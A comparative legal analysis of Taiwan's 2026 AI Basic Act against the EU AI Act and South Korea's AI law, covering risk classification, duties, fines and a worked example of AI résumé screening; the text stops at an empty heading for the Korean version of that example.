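# Taiwan's AI Basic Act compared with the AI laws of the EU, South Korea and Japan

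## What Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法), which some official pages call the AI Fundamental Act, has 20 articles on how the government should promote AI and deal with its risks. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. It is one of a few general AI statutes, along with the European Union's AI Act (2024), South Korea's AI Basic Act (passed in December 2024) and Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025).

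Taiwan's AI Basic Act tries both to help the AI industry grow, through money, data and relief from old rules, and to regulate companies according to how much harm a use of AI could do. The Act requires the government to promote AI from the day it takes effect, but most of what companies must do about risk depends on rules that ministries have yet to write.

That unevenness arises partly because a basic act sets principles and tasks for government and leaves detailed duties to later laws and regulations. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2026) sorts national approaches to AI into soft and hard law. Soft law, as in the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, guides conduct without penalties. Hard law, as in the EU and South Korea, creates binding duties and punishes breaches. Taiwan's Act fits the soft group because it sets no penalty of its own. However,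 "soft" describes the Act's effect on companies better than its effect on ministries, since most articles state what the government "shall" (應) do, and one sets a two-year deadline.

### From the first bill to the statute

According to Chang, 21 legislators led by Jason Hsu (許毓仁) introduced the first AI bill in May 2019. The Taiwan People's Party introduced another in September 2022. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) announced a government draft on 15 July 2024, according to *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). On 26 February 2025 the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, transferred the bill to MODA. Chang says it did so because high-risk AI affects national security and people's rights, and MODA already handled risk management and data governance. MODA reported to legislators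 that the cabinet approved the bill on 28 August 2025 and sent it to parliament.

The draft named no competent authority, which is normal for a basic act, but legislators insisted on one, and Article 2 now makes the NSTC the central authority. Parliament also created a national AI strategy committee under the premier, over the cabinet's objection that existing channels between ministries could handle an AI emergency. The NSTC serves as the committee's secretariat, and MODA writes the risk framework. Each sector regulator (目的事業主管機關), the ministry or agency for a field such as health, finance or labour, handles AI in its own field.

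### Promotion, and the priority clause in Article 11

The official Chinese text, the Presidential Office's (總統府) *人工智慧基本法* (2026), sets out measures to promote AI in several articles. Under Article 9, the government must budget generously for AI "within its fiscal capacity". Article 10 lists subsidies, commissions, investment, awards, guidance, and tax or financial incentives as the means of promotion, and requires an annual public report on results. Article 13 adds mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data.

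None of these articles specifies an amount, so it is hard to say how much spending the Act has caused. In November 2026, Premier Cho Jung-tai announced more than NT$130 billion over four years for the government's ten AI infrastructure projects, and about NT$11.7 billion from 2026 to 2029 for AI learning in primary and secondary schools, according to yam News's (蕃新聞) *資訊月暨教育科技展開幕 卓榮泰：投入117億推AI人才方舟* (2026).

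When the interpretation or application of relevant regulations conflicts with other regulations, Article 11 gives priority to promoting new technologies and services, provided the result satisfies the principles in Article 4. Those principles are sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. Article 11 also lets sector regulators set up experimental environments, often called sandboxes, for new AI products.

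The priority clause came from legislators, not the cabinet. Chang traces it to two bills, one from Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞) and colleagues and one from Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄) and colleagues. Both told the state to support AI development and improve the rules for it. In the wording that Chang reproduces, only Ko's bill contains the sentence about conflicting regulations. That sentence was blunter than the final law and would have had the state "give priority to safeguarding" new technologies and services and amend other laws if necessary.

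Chang thinks this clause can do very little, for two main reasons. First, Article 11 requires the government to provide 合理使用, "reasonable use", but in Taiwanese copyright law that phrase means fair use, which comes from a statute or a court's ruling on the facts, so a ministry cannot grant it. Second, Taiwan's general law on legislation, the Central Regulation Standard Act, gives a specific law precedence over a general one and has no rule that places a basic act above specific laws. Article 11 therefore does not permit anything the Copyright Act forbids. Chang adds that nobody can tell which regulations the words "relevant" and "other" refer to in the clause.

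This seems right where a specific statute gives a clear answer, but the clause could still matter where none does. Under Article 18, until new rules arrive, a sector regulator that finds a gap in existing law must fill it by interpreting Taiwan's Act, in consultation with the NSTC. An official facing two plausible readings could cite Article 11 for the more permissive one, but that reading would still have to satisfy the principles in Article 4, which include privacy and non-discrimination.

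### The articles on risk

Article 5 begins by listing outcomes that the government should avoid in AI applications. They include injury to life, liberty or property, damage to social order, national security or the environment, and breaches of law through bias, discrimination, false advertising or misinformation. Article 16 requires restriction or prohibition of applications with these outcomes "in accordance with laws and regulations". This wording means that a regulator needs a legal basis in its own field to stop an application, since the Act contains no list of banned uses.

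Article 16 also sets out the Act's main mechanism. MODA must promote a risk classification framework that fits international standards. Sector regulators must then use that framework to write risk-based rules "as needed" for managing risk, and must help industries write their own guidelines. The words "as needed" allow a regulator to conclude that its field requires no new rule.

For high-risk applications, Article 17 requires the government to define who is responsible and under what conditions, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Research and development before actual use is exempt from these liability provisions, but not from the rest of the Act. The exemption ends when a developer tests the system in a real environment or uses the research to offer a product or service.

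Article 18 gives the government two years from the Act's start, until January 2028, to make, amend or repeal the rules and measures the Act calls for. Under Article 19, any government agency that uses AI for its work or services must assess the risks, plan a response, and set usage rules or internal controls. Agencies can draw on a revised handbook on public-sector AI, which MODA issued in February 2026 after a year's trial, according to STUST's *【轉知】數位發展部公告「公部門人工智慧應用參考手冊」* (2026), a notice that the Taiwanese university passed on to its staff.

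### Whether private firms have any duties

Lawyers who write about the Act for foreign clients usually say it places no obligations on the private sector. In the Taiwan chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the law firm Lee and Li gives this as the reason there has been no enforcement. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, agree that the Act places no obligations on the private sector, and note that penalties for misusing AI come only from other legislation. Chang also reads the Act as addressing only government.

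One sentence in Article 5 does not fit this description well. If the central sector regulator, after consulting MODA, determines that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, the product or system "shall clearly display" precautions or warnings. The text does not identify who must attach the warning, but in practice it is almost certainly the firm that makes, sells or runs the product or system.

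MODA's risk framework applies Article 5's warning requirement to high-risk applications generally. The requirement could be read more narrowly, as covering only products that affect children and adolescents, because its paragraph opens with their best interests. It could also be read as a duty on the regulator, which must then make firms comply. The framework gives this second reading some support, because on a high-risk finding the regulator "shall require" the businesses it supervises to display the warning. But a firm that receives such an instruction still has a duty, and that duty comes from Article 5.

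The lawyers' statement is accurate for 2026, because a firm has no obligations under Article 5 until a regulator makes a high-risk determination, but it goes too far as a description of the Act's text.

The Act sets no penalty for a firm that leaves the warning off. A ministry could not easily add one by regulation because, as Chang points out, regulations need authority from a statute and may not exceed it, and the Act authorises no fines. A regulator would need a penalty in some other law. Ministries also face no sanction for missing their deadlines. Chang considers the Act's worst defect to be its failure to spell out what rights people have when AI affects them, rather than the missing penalties.

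### The risk classification framework

On 7 July 2026, MODA published the framework that Article 16 calls for (*人工智慧風險分類框架*, 2026). It covers only civilian AI. It is addressed to sector regulators, and private developers and users have no direct obligation to follow it. However, Tseng points out in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that the rules regulators later build on it will bind private firms.

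The word "classification" can mislead a reader who knows the EU's law, which sorts uses of AI into tiers by severity and attaches duties to each. MODA's framework sorts kinds of risk. It has three categories with 20 subcategories between them:

| Category | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A. Flaws in the technical design of the system | 8 | Security holes, lack of explainability, unfair discrimination |
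| B. Problems in operation and human interaction after deployment | 6 | Over-reliance, deepfake fraud, AI agents that exceed their authority |
| C. Effects on society and the environment | 6 | Concentration of power, worse jobs, energy use |

Category C is no worse than category A, and one product can raise risks from all three.

A regulator works through four steps. It first reviews how firms in its field use AI or plan to. It then marks which of the 20 subcategories apply to each use. The third step, judging severity, is the closest the framework comes to a risk tier. The regulator asks whether the use could cause serious harm to any of six interests: national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment. If it could, the regulator must classify the use as high-risk. If the answer is unclear, the regulator must monitor the use and assess it again in the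 next round.

This test is stricter than the framework's friendly tone toward industry would suggest. Possible harm is enough to meet it, and the regulator must ignore all existing legal, administrative and technical safeguards at this stage. But the test has no measure of "serious", so two ministries could apply it to similar products and disagree. An appendix gives examples ranging from remote hijacking of life-support equipment to data-centre electricity use that affects national carbon targets, and MODA describes these as illustrations that do not replace case-by-case judgement.

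In the fourth step, the regulator considers safeguards again. It checks whether existing law covers the risk fully, partly or hardly at all, and chooses a proportionate response to the remaining risk. The softer tools include industry codes, checklists, advice for small firms, and preference in government procurement for firms that regulate themselves. The harder ones include disclosure, impact assessments before launch, outside audits, record-keeping, and restriction or prohibition where the law allows. The regulator must also weigh what society loses by not adopting the AI. For a high-risk use, the Article 5 warning and the Article 17 arrangements for liability and remedies are compulsory, and the other measures are largely up to the regulator.

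### What the government had done by December 2026

On 21 May 2026 Premier Cho announced the national AI strategy committee, which the premier chairs, and a timetable. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports that agencies were to finish risk assessments of their own AI use by July and set up internal controls within a year. Ministries were to produce rules and industry guidelines by January 2028. The NSTC would draft the first national AI development guidelines for the committee to review.

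The committee first met on 23 June. It adopted a vision of "sovereign AI" built on local data and on free and democratic values, and chose education, medicine, finance and justice, but not employment, as demonstration fields, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).

Regulation has moved more slowly than the committee. In September 2026 the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang (蘇振綱), still described risk management and data governance as systems that the government would build over two years (Hsieh [謝], 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). As of early December, the government appears not to have published the national guidelines or any sector rules under Article 16. The financial regulator issued AI guidelines in June 2024, but they predate the Act and are administrative guidance. MODA did tell several ministries early on that it wanted them to be among the first to use its risk checklist.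 Chambers names the Ministry of Labour as one of them, which is relevant to hiring.

### A firm that screens job applicants with AI

Suppose a private company in Taiwan licenses software from a developer to screen job applicants. The software, which was trained on past hiring records, scores each application and sends the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. The other applicants receive a rejection that no person has reviewed.

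The software falls within the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems with some autonomy that use machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed keyword filter probably would not. The Act currently places no specific duties on either company. The developer does not have to register or pass a test. The employer does not have to tell applicants about the software, explain a score or have a person check the rejections. Article 15 concerns workers, but its duties fall on the government, which should use AI to protect labour rights, narrow skill gaps and help people who lose their jobs to AI. If the employer were a government agency, Article 19 would already require a risk assessment, plus usage rules or internal controls, for the same software.

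A high-risk determination would change this, and the framework points fairly clearly toward one. MODA lists systematic unequal treatment in workplace recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights. The Ministry of Labour could not argue that the harm is less severe because Taiwan already prohibits job discrimination, since existing law does not count when a regulator judges severity. The ministry would find it hard to conclude that software that rejects people unseen could not cause such harm. If it determined that the software was high-risk, it would have to require a warning, and the government would have to settle who is liable when the software discriminates. The Act does not specify whether the warning should go to the employer who buys the software or the applicant it rejects, and a warning to the employer would be of little use to the applicant. The research exemption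 would shield the developer from the liability rules while it tested the software on old applications, but not during a trial on live ones.

When parliament passed the Act, it also asked for impact assessments within three months. MODA's *AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告* (2026), the assessment on gender, reports how experts and agencies scored 18 scenarios for likelihood and impact on five-point scales. Résumé screening without human review ranked seventh, with likelihood multiplied by impact coming to 14.95 out of a possible 25. The ranking is rough because there were only 38 responses, and the report treats the scores as the respondents' perceptions at one moment. Its account of where the bias arises is more useful. Women may be poorly represented in the training data, and the indicators that define "talent" may also be skewed, so cleaning up the data would not be enough.

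In the meantime, the duties come from older laws. MODA's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026) states that existing laws, including the Employment Service Act and the Personal Data Protection Act, still apply to AI. The gender assessment makes the same point about the Gender Equality in Employment Act. Fines under these laws can be large. In *HR用 AI篩選履歷，可能觸法！* (March 2026), the recruitment site 104 Job Bank (104人力銀行) warned employers that uploading résumés to outside AI services risked fines of up to NT$15 million. It argued that applicants provide personal data so that an employer can consider hiring them, and that using a cloud service that may train its models on that data could exceed this purpose. The site also cited the risk of discrimination and of breaching its own contracts with employers, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Its argument about purpose does not depend on that interest,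 but it applies less to software that keeps the data in-house.

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will have difficulty proving it. According to MODA's human rights assessment, algorithmic discrimination may be scattered across many individual cases, which makes it harder to notice and prove than traditional discrimination. As of May 2026, no Taiwanese court had ruled on algorithmic discrimination, according to Chambers.

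## The EU AI Act: duties set by risk tier

Taiwan's Act leaves ministries to decide which uses of AI need binding rules. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly decides this in its own text. It bans some uses, sets long lists of duties for others, and sets fines for companies that break the rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the largest part, the duties for high-risk AI.

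The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current text. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI there or if people in the EU use the output, so a Taiwanese developer whose software screens applicants for a French employer has to comply. None of the Act applies to research done before a product reaches the market, which is a broader exemption than Taiwan's, but real-world testing is not exempt.

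### The four tiers

Summaries of the Act usually describe four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would be high-risk and also have transparency duties.

Article 5 contains the prohibitions. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm
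- exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, with the same result
- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

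The EU AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as public authorities. The 2021 proposal limited the ban to public authorities, and some compliance guides still describe it that way.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A company can breach them unintentionally if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

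Article 50 sets the transparency duties. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them.

For all other AI systems, such as spam filters, the only duty concerns AI literacy, and it applies in every tier. Firms originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the Omnibus weakened the duty, so they now only have to take measures to support it.

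### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for AI to be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, if the product is covered by the safety laws in Annex I, as lifts and medical devices are, and needs an assessment by an outside body. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

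A use on the Annex III list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) limits this exception to systems that do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
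- prepare for an assessment

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance at work. Almost any software that scores job applicants profiles them.

The provider itself judges whether the exception applies. Before selling the system, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and it must show the documentation to authorities on request. Providers have an interest in deciding that their products are exempt, so it matters that outsiders can use the database to spot doubtful cases. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have ended registration for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council restored it in their agreement of May 2026, according to the consultancy iason. However, the final law shortened the database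 entry, and providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption there.

Under Taiwan's framework, each ministry is asked to judge severity use by use. EU legislators made that judgement in advance for whole areas, which gives firms more certainty, although the limits of the exception remain unclear. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft when public consultation closed on 23 July.

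### What providers and deployers must do

The provider carries most of the burden. For a high-risk system, it must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9)
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12)
- give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits (Article 13)
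- design the system so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14)
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The provider also needs a quality management system. Before sale, it must put the AI system through a conformity assessment against these requirements, then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the AI system, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. After sale, it must monitor the AI system's performance, correct faults and report serious incidents.

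Deployers have fewer duties than providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists them in full. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

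### General-purpose models

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Article 51 presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, since better methods can make a model more capable without more compute, but a developer can estimate it before training ends. Taiwan's Act has no comparable rules.

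A firm that builds hiring software on another company's model is normally the provider of the software but not of the model, so it depends on the model's developer for some of the information it needs to comply.

### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, sought to delay them. The duties would start after the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, or at the latest in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. The final law dropped that condition and made the latest dates the fixed start dates.

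Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The European Union justified the delay mainly by its own late preparations. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show providers how to comply, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The EU argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs needlessly. These arguments do not depend on high-risk AI being safer than legislators had thought. Competitiveness was also a motive. In its announcement, republished in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council called the law a step towards "a more competitive European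 Union".

The Omnibus also simplified several duties:

- Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can use a shorter form for technical documentation.
- Machinery moves out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
- Where other product laws already give equal protection, the Commission can limit overlapping AI Act duties.
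- Member states have until August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox.

Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the proposal as a rollback of protections. They objected in part to a plan to let providers exempt their own systems without registering them. Parliament and the Council reversed that plan, but the groups did not stop the delay. The delay deprives the people these systems assess of at least 16 months of protection because standards bodies and governments were late. Starting without standards would have left firms guessing how to comply, but the EU could have reduced that problem by starting the simpler duties first, such as telling people that AI is assessing them.

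As of December 2026, the timetable and maximum fines are:

| Rules | Start date | Maximum fine (share of worldwide annual turnover) |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
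| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

### Fines and enforcement

Fines for large companies are capped at the higher of the two amounts, and fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to slightly larger companies, except for breaches of the bans. The fine for giving authorities misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

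National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave the Office exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, if an AI developer sold hiring software based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer that used the software.

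There is little evidence yet of how strictly authorities will enforce the Act. About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them, and that responsibility was scattered among many national bodies.

### The job-screening example under EU law

If an employer in the EU uses the software from the Taiwanese example, which scores job applicants and rejects low scorers without human review, the developer is the provider under the Act and the employer is the deployer.

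Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates because these systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects and livelihoods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include a tool that ranks candidates by comparing CVs with past hiring data, even when recruiters can override it. Software that only organises CVs in a searchable database, or schedules interviews, is exempt. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take screening software out of the high-risk class, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Employment Spotlight*. The software does not qualify for the exception in any case, because it profiles applicants.

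Risk management would require the developer to identify who might lose out, such as women or disabled applicants, and to test whether its countermeasures work. The data rules address this product's main weakness, which is that past hiring records reflect the preferences of past recruiters. The Omnibus lets a developer use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The developer must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Testing for bias against women does not need this permission, since EU law does not class a person's sex as sensitive data.

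The developer would record its tests and design choices in the technical documentation and then carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so no independent body has to check hiring software before it goes on sale. A biased product could carry the CE mark until a complaint or inspection reveals the bias.

Human oversight falls mainly to the employer. The Act requires the employer to give someone the training and authority to intervene, but it does not require a person to review every rejection. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It generally forbids decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent, and one of its recitals gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Rejections that no person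 reviewed may therefore already be illegal.

The employer would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system, which Taiwan's warning rule may not require. A rejected applicant in the EU could complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision. The developer and the employer could each be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching their own duties.

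None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Until 2 December 2027, an applicant in the EU must rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, much as an applicant in Taiwan does. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before that date unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A recital in the original Act treats a change as significant if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment. That test is hard to apply to software that never had such an assessment. A developer that releases its product in November 2027 and makes only minor updates could keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements.

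## South Korea and Japan: two laws that put promotion first

The South Korean and Japanese laws both put industrial policy first. Each sets up a central body under the head of government, requires a national AI plan, and commits the state to supporting research, data and training. South Korea's law also imposes duties on companies, with fines for some breaches. Japan's law requires businesses to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty if they don't.

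### How South Korea promotes AI

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Korean Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. The parties hardly disagreed about AI, even though President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi (2025) points out in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act's promotion clauses use broad concepts such as "AI technology", while its regulation mainly targets two narrower classes, high-impact AI and generative AI.

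The Ministry of Science and ICT writes a master plan every three years, and a committee under the president approves it. If the committee recommends a change to a law or system, the responsible ministry must plan how to make it. The chapter on industry has more articles than any other (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). It covers training data, standards, start-ups, skilled workers, regional clusters and data centres.

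The South Korean government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF is a Washington think tank that usually opposes broad technology regulation. It approves of the national strategy and most of the industrial policy, but objects to the Act giving small firms priority for support, arguing that large firms are better able to pay for expensive research.

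### What Korean companies must do

The duties fall on "AI business operators". According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), these are companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that provide products or services incorporating it. Neither group matches the EU's "provider" or "deployer". A company can be a deployer under EU law just by using AI in its own work, which would not make it an operator under Korean law.

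| Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, ensure human supervision, keep records |
| High-impact or generative AI in a product or service | Tell users in advance |
| Content made by generative AI | Label it as AI-generated |
| Training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the ministry |
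| Large foreign company with no Korean office | Appoint a domestic representative |

Under South Korea's law, AI is high-impact if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed field. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields, including energy, health care, transport, student assessment, and "employment and loan assessments". The government can add others by decree. Unlike the EU, Korea does not ban any uses of AI outright.

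Companies judge for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, but can ask the ministry to confirm it. The draft enforcement decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply and required operators to publish their main safety measures, except for trade secrets, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. The Act encourages operators to assess the impact of high-impact AI on people's rights, but does not require it.

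The decree sets the compute threshold at ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so fewer models meet it. Under the decree, foreign companies need a representative if they have annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won (about US$21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*. A company can be fined only if it fails to give users advance notice, fails to appoint a required representative, or disobeys a corrective order. If a company never writes a risk plan, the ministry must investigate and order it to comply before the company can be fined. The maximum fine would mean little to a large company, and it is far below the EU's maximum for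 similar breaches.

The government is not collecting these fines for now. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree, it promised a grace period of at least one year, which could end as early as 22 January 2027. Korea's duties for high-impact AI nevertheless took effect almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties for AI used in hiring are due to start.

### What has happened since January 2026

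Amendments so far have mostly expanded the Act's promotion measures. One, promulgated two days before the Act took effect, added support for the cost of using AI products and for new research institutes. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that from 21 July, public bodies had to consider AI products first when buying, and the state became responsible for supporting people who have difficulty using AI. In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that another amendment had passed, requiring publicly funded training data to go into a shared national hub.

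The duties have caused more trouble. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency rules, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). In late October, the ministry had still not issued two notices on how to meet the duties for high-impact AI and for models above the compute threshold, though it had published drafts in March and July. The ministry is also revising its guideline on what counts as high-impact and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

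Legislators did not wait for the ministry and introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would loosen the law by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Two others would extend it. One of these would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security, and the other would add AI that assigns work and manages staff after hiring to the high-impact class.

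On 6 November, the presidential committee decided that ministries should normally amend the Korean Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties rather than add to them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee allowed for quick legislation if AI misuse puts lives or basic rights at real risk and existing laws cannot deal with it. A study group of about 50 people from academia, industry and civil society has been discussing reforms since March, and a smaller group began drafting the wording in September.

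### The dispute over the Korean duties

ITIF thinks the regulatory part of the Act could undermine the rest. It argues that the definition of an AI system is so broad that it could cover statistical models in spreadsheets, that labels are easy to get around, and that training compute does not reliably predict risk. It also objects to the paperwork for high-impact AI. It thinks ministries should set measurable outcomes for AI in their fields and test whether products achieve them.

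The complaint about definitions is weaker than it looks, because the high-impact duties apply to a spreadsheet model only if it is used in a listed field and could seriously affect people. Someone refused a loan because of a spreadsheet's output needs as much protection as someone refused because of a neural network's. The argument for testing outcomes is better, because a company can write an excellent risk plan for a biased product. But tests on products already in use detect harm after it has happened, and investigators would still need records to trace its cause.

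Korean business groups have asked for narrower changes. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests, which Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) summarises. The federation wants the law to treat AI that a company uses only internally differently from AI sold to customers, unless the internal AI is high-impact. It also points out that the legal definition of generative AI, which refers to imitating the structure of input data, could cover software that only produces scores or probabilities.

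The federation also wants to require developers to give their business customers the information those customers need to comply, which would help companies that buy AI. Developers currently only have to make an effort to do this. The federation would drop the duty to publish safety measures, because it says much of the content is confidential technology. However, the draft decree already protected trade secrets, and dropping the duty would leave the public with less information.

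Civil society groups think the law demands too little. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that when the draft decree came out, they called its regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned of damage to competitiveness. Byoung-il Oh, who leads the digital rights group Jinbonet, wrote about the main objections for APC, an international network of such groups. They are that the Act bans no practices, sets weak penalties, exempts defence and national security, and defines the people AI affects without giving them rights or remedies. Oh asks how job seekers could recognise bias in recruitment AI and challenge it.

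Oh slightly overstates the point about rights. Article 3 says that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. But this is a general principle with no procedure for claiming an explanation, so the objection about remedies still holds. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, made much the same criticism at a seminar in November 2026. Jung also wants the government to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule before legislating.

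### The job-screening example in South Korea

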